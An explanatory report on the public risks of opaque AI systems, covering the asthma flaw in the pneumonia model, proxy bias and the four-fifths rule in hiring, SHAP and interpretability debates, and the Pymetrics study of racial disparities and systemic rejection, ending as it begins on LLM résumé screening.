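# Public risks from opaque AI systems, from biased employment decisions to physical harm

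## What makes an AI system opaque, and how opacity can lead to harm

An AI system is opaque when someone who needs to know why it reached a decision cannot find out. That person may be the engineer who built it, the doctor who relies on it, the applicant it turned down, or an investigator trying to work out what went wrong. Opacity depends as much on who is asking as on the machine, though the popular term "black box" suggests that it belongs to the machine alone. For example, the staff who maintain a lender's credit model may understand it fully while the people it scores cannot find out how it works. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls this dependence on the user an underappreciated feature of opacity.

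Such systems already influence many decisions with large consequences. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists software that scans résumés and predicts job performance, loan decisions that a model has largely made before the loan officer presents them, personalised insurance prices, and risk scores in criminal courts. Hospitals also use predictive models, and cars use them to steer and brake. The possible harms range from being denied a job interview to dying in a car crash. Opacity does not cause any of these harms on its own, and some would happen even with a transparent system.

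### From examples to a decision

Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer fits a formula to past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a spam filter. People label many messages as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which characteristics go with the label, such as the phrase "magic weight loss pill" or a particular sending address. The resulting set of correlations is the model. Nobody had to write a rule about weight loss pills, and the filter can contain one without anyone at the company knowing.

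Baumann describes the same steps for decisions about people. Each person has a set of features *x* (income, debts, years in a job). For past cases, the lender also knows the outcome *Y*, such as whether the borrower repaid. Fitting a model to these cases produces a function *f* that turns features into a prediction, *ŷ = f(x)*. For a new applicant, nobody knows *Y* yet, so the lender uses *ŷ* in its place, approving the loan if *ŷ* is above a threshold *τ* and refusing it otherwise. If the model returns a 0.71 chance of repayment and the threshold is 0.75, the lender refuses the loan.

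The score comes from the fitted model, while the lender sets the threshold based on how many bad loans it will tolerate. An applicant refused at 0.71 could reasonably ask about either. How hard the score is to explain depends on *f*. In logistic regression, an old statistical method, *f* is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, and a person can read the weights. A neural network passes the features through many layers of arithmetic with thousands or billions of fitted numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The network's calculation is fully specified, but it doesn't provide a reason in terms that a person could follow.

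### Secrecy, complexity and the untrained reader

That last difficulty is technical opacity, which remains even with full access to the model. It is one of three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article and that *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates. Burrell attributes technical opacity to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and the way humans reason. The second form is deliberate opacity, in which a company or agency keeps the model, its data or its records secret. The third, which Burrell called technical illiteracy, occurs when the information is available but the person who needs it lacks the training to read it.

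Even a simple algorithm can be kept secret, as New York City's school admissions lottery shows. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe a matching procedure made of priority rules and random numbers, which the city does not disclose to parents or students. Officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts Burrell's point that each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. A court order can end secrecy, but a judge would learn little from the weights of a neural network. A plain-language notice helps untrained readers, but not engineers who can't follow the model either. In practice, a system can be opaque in more than one way, as when a vendor keeps secret a model that outsiders would struggle to understand anyway.

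Cofone and Strandburg think that the debate has given technical opacity too much attention. Whoever builds a system determines how technically opaque it will be by choosing the type of model. Even if nobody can follow how the model works, the builder can disclose its objective, its training data and its error rates for different groups. This argument seems right for a regulator or a journalist, but these disclosures help less when someone wants to know why they were refused, because error rates don't explain an individual decision.

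### The pneumonia model

The standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US research project from the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

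Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers nevertheless rejected the networks for use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

The reason was a rule found by a different model, one that learned readable if-then rules. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to help decide who needed to be in hospital, so using it would have steered asthmatics away from the treatment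 that had kept them alive.

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks, fitted to the same data, had certainly learned the pattern too, though nobody could look inside them to check. The researchers could fix the asthma problem, for example by dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about problems they had not found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the networks might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. No patient came to harm, because no hospital used the networks, but the case shows how a dangerous flaw could go unnoticed.

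Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent died, and 46 features for each. They fitted a type of model whose output is a plain sum:

log-odds of death = *β₀* + Σ *fⱼ(xⱼ)* + Σ *fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

Here *β₀* is a baseline, each *fⱼ* is a curve that anyone can plot for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map for a pair of features. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) converts the total score *s* into a probability. A baseline risk of 10 percent corresponds to a score of about −2.2. A very high fever adds one point, which raises the score to −1.2 and the risk to 23 percent.

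The new model also contained the asthma pattern. Suppose, hypothetically, that asthma subtracts half a point from a patient's score. An otherwise average patient's score then drops from −2.2 to −2.7, which lowers the predicted risk from 10 percent to about 6 percent. A hospital that admits everyone above 8 percent would send that patient home. A doctor looking at the asthma graph can spot the problem and set the term to zero, which returns the predicted risk to 10 percent, so the hospital admits the patient.

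The graphs showed that, besides asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. Nobody in the 1990s had noticed this. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, which led to the discovery that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. For 91 percent of patients, the heart rate was recorded as zero, meaning it was normal or had not been measured.

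The logistic regression that the researchers preferred had also learned the asthma pattern, but because the model was readable, someone who knew that asthma is dangerous could see the flaw and easily repair it by changing one weight. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of lecture slides (Caruana, 2022), describes even the unrepaired model as a good one for a health insurer, which wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients actually get. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide on that care.

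### How bias enters, and how US law measures it

In the pneumonia data, asthma was a proxy for early intensive care, meaning an input that stood in for it. Proxies also cause much of the trouble in hiring and lending. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gives the usual account of how this happens. Zuiderveen Borgesius breaks that account down into five unintentional routes to discrimination.

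Bias can start with the choice of target. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" by something measurable, such as high sales or rarely being late. If people from immigrant families live further from work on average, and so depend more on unreliable transport, choosing punctuality as the target puts them at a disadvantage however well they do the job.

Labels carry over earlier prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applicants, using past admission decisions as the examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the human selectors had. A British medical journal wrote that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Amazon's scrapped recruiting tool is a later example. The sample can also be skewed even when every label in it is accurate. If police stop more people in certain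 neighbourhoods, their records will contain more crime from there, and a model fitted to those records will direct police back to the same neighbourhoods.

The choice of features matters because an employer never records everything relevant about an applicant. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, use the reputation of an applicant's university as an example. It may be a poor indicator of job skills, and members of some protected groups attend famous universities less often, so the model judges them less accurately than other applicants. More detailed information would help, but unlike the name of the university, it costs money to collect.

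The hardest cases involve variables that predict accurately but are also proxies for a trait such as race. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Because US cities are racially segregated, distance also carries information about race. Evolv dropped the variable, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious point at which such a correlation becomes too strong to accept. They worry less about employers who hide deliberate discrimination inside a model, because they think discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little by hiding it this way.

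US law addresses such discrimination through two doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact, or "adverse impact" in hiring guidance, means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) sums up disparate treatment as "formal" or "intentional" and disparate impact as "unjustified" or "avoidable". Most of the routes above lead to disparate impact because they don't require anyone to intend discrimination.

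The usual first measurement is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The rates are 30 percent and 22 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, a selection process with a ratio below 0.8 should be scrutinized. The rule is a rough test, and in this example the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 if the tool had passed three more women.

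According to Barocas and Selbst, an employer can still defend a practice that produces a low ratio by arguing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. They argue that this test works reasonably well for models that are "not good enough", because a faulty model is hard to defend as job-related, but badly for models that are "too good", which find a real correlation that happens to track race or sex.

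Anyone who knows how many people in each group applied and how many were selected can calculate an impact ratio without examining how the model works. But the employer or its software vendor holds those counts, and a rejected applicant knows only the decision in their own case.

### Explanations after the fact

If a model is too complex to read, its operator can try to explain it from outside. Feature-attribution methods explain one decision at a time by dividing the model's score among the inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

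Suppose a loan model has only two inputs and an average score of 0.40, and an applicant scores 0.70. SHAP divides the difference of 0.30 between the inputs. Knowing only the applicant's income would move the expected score from 0.40 to 0.50, and knowing only the debts would move it to 0.55. If income is added first, it gets 0.10 and debts get the remaining 0.20. If debts are added first, each input gets 0.15. SHAP averages over the two orders and credits income with 0.125 and debts with 0.175. With more inputs there are more orders to average over, but the shares still add up to the difference, so the result looks like an itemised list of what each input contributed.

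The problem lies in the phrase "knowing only the income", because the model cannot run without a value for debts. The method has to fill in values from other people. If it uses the debts of people with similar incomes, an input that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. If it picks values at random, it tests the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Both conventions are in use, and they can divide the credit for the same decision differently.

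A faithful explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, not merely plausible ones. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that after-the-fact explanations cannot be completely faithful. Rudin mainly criticizes a related technique, which fits a second, simpler model to imitate the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

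A simple model can accurately predict an opaque system's outputs and still misrepresent how the system produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. Baumann reports another ProPublica finding, that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classed as high-risk. Rudin's criticism does not apply to this finding, because it compares outcomes and does not depend on how COMPAS calculates its scores.

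The common way to explain an AI system's result for an image is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the result. Rudin shows two maps that look almost the same for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

Attribution is still useful for finding suspicious patterns that someone will then investigate, even if it is rough. Had SHAP existed in the 1990s, running it on the pneumonia network would quite likely have shown that asthma lowered the scores, and a doctor could then have investigated why. Giving a person the reason for a decision takes more accuracy, especially where the law requires specific reasons, as it does for the adverse action notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse.

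### The case for readable models, and the replies

Rudin proposes that developers stop explaining black boxes and instead build models that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a strict version of this proposal, under which nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. Black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this standard.

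The proposal depends on the claim that readable models are usually almost as accurate as opaque ones, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. Rudin also points to a model with three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those inputs, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

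The pneumonia results are mixed on whether readable models are less accurate. In the 1990s, choosing a readable model meant giving up 0.09 of AUC on one dataset, a large loss that presumably meant ranking some patients less accurately. By 2015, the readable model scored 0.857 on the other dataset, ahead of 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box method. But models described as readable were becoming harder to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with over 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the handful that matter most for one patient, but nobody will take in the whole model. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once.

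Zachary Lipton, quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, warns that demanding transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. Rudin partly concedes this for computer vision, where deep learning is far ahead and "interpretable" is harder to define, but thinks partly readable designs are possible there too. For tables of data about applicants or defendants, the evidence favours Rudin, though much of it comes from Rudin's own projects. The accuracy argument for a black box is much stronger for a car that has to recognise a pedestrian from camera images.

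Companies also defend secrecy itself, arguing for example that people would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg answer that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect proxies, people can change the features it uses, the change is worth the expense or effort, and it makes them look more eligible without making them so. A borrower who pays off debts after learning that they matter has become more creditworthy, so the last condition is not met.

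The other defence is trade secrecy, which protects investment from competitors who would copy it. Competitors can usually learn a product's secrets eventually by buying it and taking it apart. With a scoring system, there is no product to buy, only thousands of separate decisions about different people, so they may never discover how it works. Cofone and Strandburg accept that some protection can be justified, but point out that a company can disclose to an auditor what it does not disclose to competitors. Rudin argues that companies have a financial incentive to keep models opaque, because nobody has a business plan for selling a model made of three rules about age and past crimes.

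### When opacity contributes to harm

Opacity can contribute to harm before a system is released, when the developers, buyers or regulators who could have fixed a flaw don't see it. The pneumonia networks came close to this. Better testing may help these groups as much as an explanation would.

After an AI system is released, opacity can leave victims unable to detect or contest what happened to them. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that someone who does not know why a system decided against them can hardly judge whether it discriminated. This is true even when the company knows about the flaw. When victims cannot complain, the harm lasts longer, because complaints are one way organisations learn about their mistakes.

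Opacity can also mislead the operator who is supposed to supervise the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere, and it gets worse when the operator does not know what the recommendation leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

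Other harms would have occurred even if the system had been transparent. If an employer rejects applicants who live far away, it can explain the decision faithfully and they still won't get the job. The medical school's human selectors had discriminated for years without a computer. In such cases the rule does what the organisation wanted, although an explanation may give the victim grounds for a complaint or shame the organisation into changing the rule.

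Three questions apply to any case in which an opaque system appears to have hurt someone. Did the failure lie in the model, its data, the threshold, or the people using it? What was hidden, and from whom? Would an explanation have changed the outcome? It could have done so only if it was faithful and reached someone able to act on it in time. The answers can be mundane. If a defendant's COMPAS form contains a typing error, the failure is in data entry, and the form is hidden from the defendant. A printout of the inputs could be enough to correct the error, without any explanation of the model.

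## Pymetrics: four million job applications scored by one company's games

Employers and their software vendors usually do not disclose how many applicants they select. But Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play computer games, gave outside researchers the records of more than four million applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes those records, is the first study to follow the same applicants across many employers that rely on one vendor's algorithms.

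They looked for two kinds of harm. One was a racial gap in recommendations, although pymetrics' own researchers had found none large enough to prompt scrutiny. The other was that some people might fail the same vendor's screening wherever they applied, without knowing that the employers shared a vendor.

### How the games produce a recommendation

For each role, at least 50 of the employer's current employees play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish them from random people in its database. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), an audit that pymetrics paid for, explains that these employees should be high performers. The model compares them with other players rather than with people who tried the job and did it badly. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays like the employer's current staff, which does not necessarily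 mean that they would be good at the job.

Employers send applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 games, 12 of which are the same for every position. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. One game tests risk tolerance by having players pop balloons. The model for the position turns the applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 produces "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". Pymetrics reuses the results if the same person applies for another position that uses pymetrics within 330 days.

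On average, 41.8 percent of applications ended in "do not recommend". The employer then decided whom to interview, but Bommasani and colleagues could not observe those decisions. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is plausible, but they also cite research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking 18 to 31 percent of the time.

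The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most of the employers are large, and their industries range from finance to manufacturing and warehousing. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not veto or edit the findings.

### Pooled and per-position results

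When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they got the same reassuring result as the company. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

Pooling results across jobs can hide large gaps between groups. In a hypothetical example, two jobs each attract 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model for the first job recommends 30 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, and the model for the second does the reverse. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. Across both jobs, the models recommend 45 percent of each group (900 of 2,000 applicants), so the pooled ratio is 1.0, even though group A applicants for the first job are half as likely to be recommended as group B applicants.

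Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 80 percent of applicants to one job are recommended and 40 percent of applicants to another, with the same rates for groups A and B. If nine in ten members of group A apply for the second job and nine in ten members of group B apply for the first, the pooled rates are 44 percent for A and 76 percent for B, a ratio of 0.58.

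US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately. A low ratio can be a matter of luck when few people apply, so they also required the gap to be statistically significant. If the group in question has selection rate *s₁* and *n₁* applicants, and the most selected group has rate *s₂* and *n₂* applicants, the test is:

*z* = (*s₂* − *s₁*) / √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*) ]

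Here *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and *z* must be at least 1.96, the usual cutoff for a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. The screening tool in the earlier example passed 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women. Its impact ratio of 0.73 is below 0.8, but *p̂* is 93/350, or 0.266, and *z* is only 1.68, so the position would not count as showing adverse impact. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 5.3 and the position would count.

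Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 percent. This reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. They also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
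|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 10.62 percent is a share of the 772 positions the researchers could test, out of 1,746 in total. The 25.87 percent refers to applications, 39,986 of them. Among Black applicants, 30.70 percent applied for at least one of the 82 positions. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), wrongly gives 26 percent as the share of applicants.

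If every group had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group at each flagged position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to these positions, so their selection rate was on average about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group.

In *Q&A*, an interview with the researchers, Smith (2026) asked why earlier work had missed this. Sarah Bana, a lead author, described a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said this was roughly the pattern they found. Judging by the published figures, though, pooling seems mostly to have averaged large gaps at a minority of positions with small or no gaps elsewhere, rather than making opposite gaps cancel out. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white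 applicants, so few leaned strongly the other way.

Grouping the positions by occupation also hides most of the adverse impact. For Black applicants, the average impact ratio was 0.94 in sales and 0.81 in computing and mathematics, both above the 0.8 threshold, yet 16.7 percent of the computing and mathematics positions showed adverse impact. The average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In that group, only eight positions were large enough to test for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants.

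Sex made much less difference than race. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. When Bommasani and colleagues combined race and sex, 43.84 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase probably comes from the method, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

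### Why earlier checks looked clean

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) states that it corrects all its algorithms for bias before release and checks them frequently afterwards. Wilson and colleagues examined the first of these claims in the summer of 2020. They read the source code, confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs, and tried unsuccessfully to get a biased model past the company's tests by manipulating the employee data. They also found that a second data scientist reviewed every model, along with a checklist of more than 100 questions, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed.

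The audit and the later study can both be right, because they concern different people. Pymetrics tests each model on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group, and releases it only if every impact ratio is at least 0.8. But applicants for a particular job are not a random sample of that group. Suppose a model rewards fast play, and Black and white players in the reference group are equally fast. If an employer finds its white applicants mostly at universities and its Black applicants mostly among older people changing careers, the model may well favour the white applicants because they are younger.

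Wilson and colleagues saw this weakness but could not fully resolve it. They thought the company's annual tests on real applicants were a reasonable safeguard, but those tests were outside the scope of the audit. Pymetrics says it replaces any model that fails them. Some of the 82 positions may therefore have used models that the company later withdrew, since the study includes applications from all four years. Another possibility is that the annual tests missed the gaps.

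Bana guesses that behaviour in the games, such as balloon-popping, works as a proxy for race, and she points out that risk aversion looks very different for someone at the poverty line. The audit offers some support for this. Wilson and colleagues compared pairs of racial groups on each of the 64 features the models used and found significant differences in 17.5 percent of the comparisons. Women and men differed more often, on 29.7 percent of features, yet hardly any positions showed adverse impact by sex, so different play does not necessarily lead to different selection rates.

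Bana also suspects that many of the workforces used as examples were not very diverse. If most of the 50 employees share a background, a model can learn how people from that background tend to play, a flaw similar to the one in the British medical school's program. But the researchers had no data on the employees used as examples, and Bana says they have no causal evidence.

The data end in 2022, the year pymetrics changed owners, and its models may have improved since. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a July 2025 audit by the firm BABL AI, which used applications from 2024 and was done to comply with New York City's audit law. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the larger racial groups, 59.0 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for white and 53.9 percent for Asian applicants. This is encouraging, but the figures leave out 317,513 people whose race was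 unknown, about two-thirds of the total. They also again pool all positions, so they cannot show whether gaps remain at individual ones.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

### Rejection by every employer

An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Hiring may be close to one, since by May 2023 more than 60 percent of the 100 largest US companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. A flaw in a shared algorithm can hurt the same applicant at several employers, whereas an unfair recruiter affects applicants at only one. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply for.

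An applicant can be rejected by several companies because they use the same model. The researchers found 42 models that pymetrics used for more than one company. Because the platform also reuses a person's game results, someone who applies to two companies with the same model gets the same score at both. Few applicants were in this situation. More often, the companies used different models, but these had similar inputs and could still reject the same people.

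Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied for exactly ten. The figure for ten positions has received more attention, but it is based on only 522 applicants, about 20 of whom got no recommendation. The figure for four positions is based on 35,712 applicants. Most applicants, 84 percent, applied only once, so they could not be rejected repeatedly.

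Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance alone, so the researchers compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with a baseline. If every position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, the chance of four rejections out of four would be 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, and the chance of ten out of ten would be about 0.1 percent. The researchers' baseline uses the real rejection rate of each position. In effect, it replaces one person who applies to firms X, Y and Z with three randomly chosen people who apply to one firm each, and measures how often all three are rejected. For every number of applications, the observed rate was significantly higher than this baseline.

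The models' decisions were correlated, but this does not mean they were wrong. Employers who want the same skills will tend to reject the same people even if each judges them separately. Attributing the excess to the shared vendor would require knowing how often real applicants are rejected by every employer they apply to when those employers do not share a vendor.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with data from the largest earlier study of first-round screening. For that study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021, varying details such as names that signal race. Bommasani's team treated applications with the same name and other key details as coming from one person, and counted how often that person got no callback. The results were very close to the baseline. The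 observed rate was 58.2 percent for two applications, against a baseline of 57.7 percent, and 0.5 percent for twenty, against 0.4 percent. Bommasani's team concludes that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weak evidence because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to turn down. Rejections would look independent in such data under almost any screening system. Real applicants differ in ability, which the researchers acknowledge they could not measure. The fictitious applications were also all for entry-level jobs in the US, while the most common city in the pymetrics data is London.

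*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the idea that a shared algorithm must exclude the same people everywhere. If firms hire one after another, and each takes the top-ranked candidate still available, someone the first firm passes over can be ranked top for a later one. This helps people in a ranking with a limited number of applicants, but it helps less for someone below a fixed cutoff like the one in the pymetrics data, because their score stays the same however many better candidates have already found jobs.

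Bommasani and colleagues tested whether people could escape systemic rejection by applying more widely. They could test this directly because a model always gives the same score for the same gameplay. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody would have been rejected by all 495.

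Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had assessed them. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which they drew at random. The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1 percent at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In a sample of 939, 0.1 percent is about one person, so the exact number of applications depends on the results of a few hard-to-place people. Almost nobody submits 25 applications, as only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants applied for 20 or more pymetrics positions.

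### Whether the racial gaps were unlawful

About 40 percent of applicants reported their race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm, since the totals omit applicants of unknown race and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They are right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who did not.

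The study also applies a US rule and US racial categories to applicants worldwide. India is the second most common country of residence among those who gave one. US law may not apply to some of the flagged positions.

Even for a US job, an impact ratio below 0.8 does not make a test illegal, because the employer can defend it as job-related. It is unknown how strong that defence would be here. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure whether the people the models recommended did better work, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Wilson and colleagues also left the games' validity out of their audit, and encouraged pymetrics to publish the validation results it had shown them in confidence. Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This would test whether the games predict anything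 useful about the job, which a company cannot learn if it interviews only people with high scores.

Federal enforcement of these rules is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. Its opinion covers the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still face lawsuits because liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines.

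### Whether readable models would have revealed the gap

Pymetrics' models were deliberately opaque to applicants and the public, but less opaque to the company. Wilson and colleagues describe the models as interpretable, and did not need an explanation tool such as SHAP because they had the code and the training data.

Inspecting the models would probably not have exposed the racial gaps. Doctors could recognise the asthma error in the pneumonia model, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a weight on balloon-popping relates to race. An impact ratio also depends on who applies, so the same weights can produce an acceptable ratio at one employer and a poor one at another. Finding the gaps therefore requires counting outcomes by group for each position.

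Once the counts show a problem, a data scientist can use a readable model to find features that carry a lot of weight and differ between the groups, remove one, and check whether the new model still predicts well. An explanation to an individual applicant would have helped less. She might learn, accurately, that she played the games too cautiously, and could reasonably ask what that has to do with the job, but she would not learn that the model recommended other groups far more often.

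Pymetrics always had the counts, and an employer that collected data on race could have checked its own positions. Bana's impression is that firms often do not know how their screening affects the applicant pool. Outsiders have little data, and in July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring even the annual reports on workforce demographics that larger employers file. Those reports count employees rather than applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate a screening tool's impact ratio, but they give regulators some idea of where to look.

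Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union does for very large online platforms. Their access to the pymetrics data ended on December 31, 2025, and the agreement required them to delete it within 24 hours.

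## Language models that screen résumés

Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from past résumés to mark down applicants who appeared to be women, Reuters reported in 2018. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the model lowered the rank of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) notes that it also penalised graduates of all-women's colleges. Removing some of these terms did not guarantee that the tool would stop penalising women, because a college, a sport or a turn of phrase can each be a proxy for sex.

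Many employers now screen résumés with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM does not need an employer's past hiring decisions because it has already learned from a large body of general text. The employer describes the task in a written instruction, or prompt. An auditor could list the 64 features that pymetrics' models used, but an LLM processes the whole résumé, and any word may affect the result. LLMs therefore have a high degree of technical opacity, so researchers have learned most of what they know about bias in these models by changing the input and observing the output.

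### How a paired-résumé experiment works

In a paired-résumé experiment, researchers submit the same résumé twice and change only the name or another cue to the applicant's identity. Economists first did this with human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago received 50 percent more callbacks when they had white-sounding names than when they had Black-sounding names.

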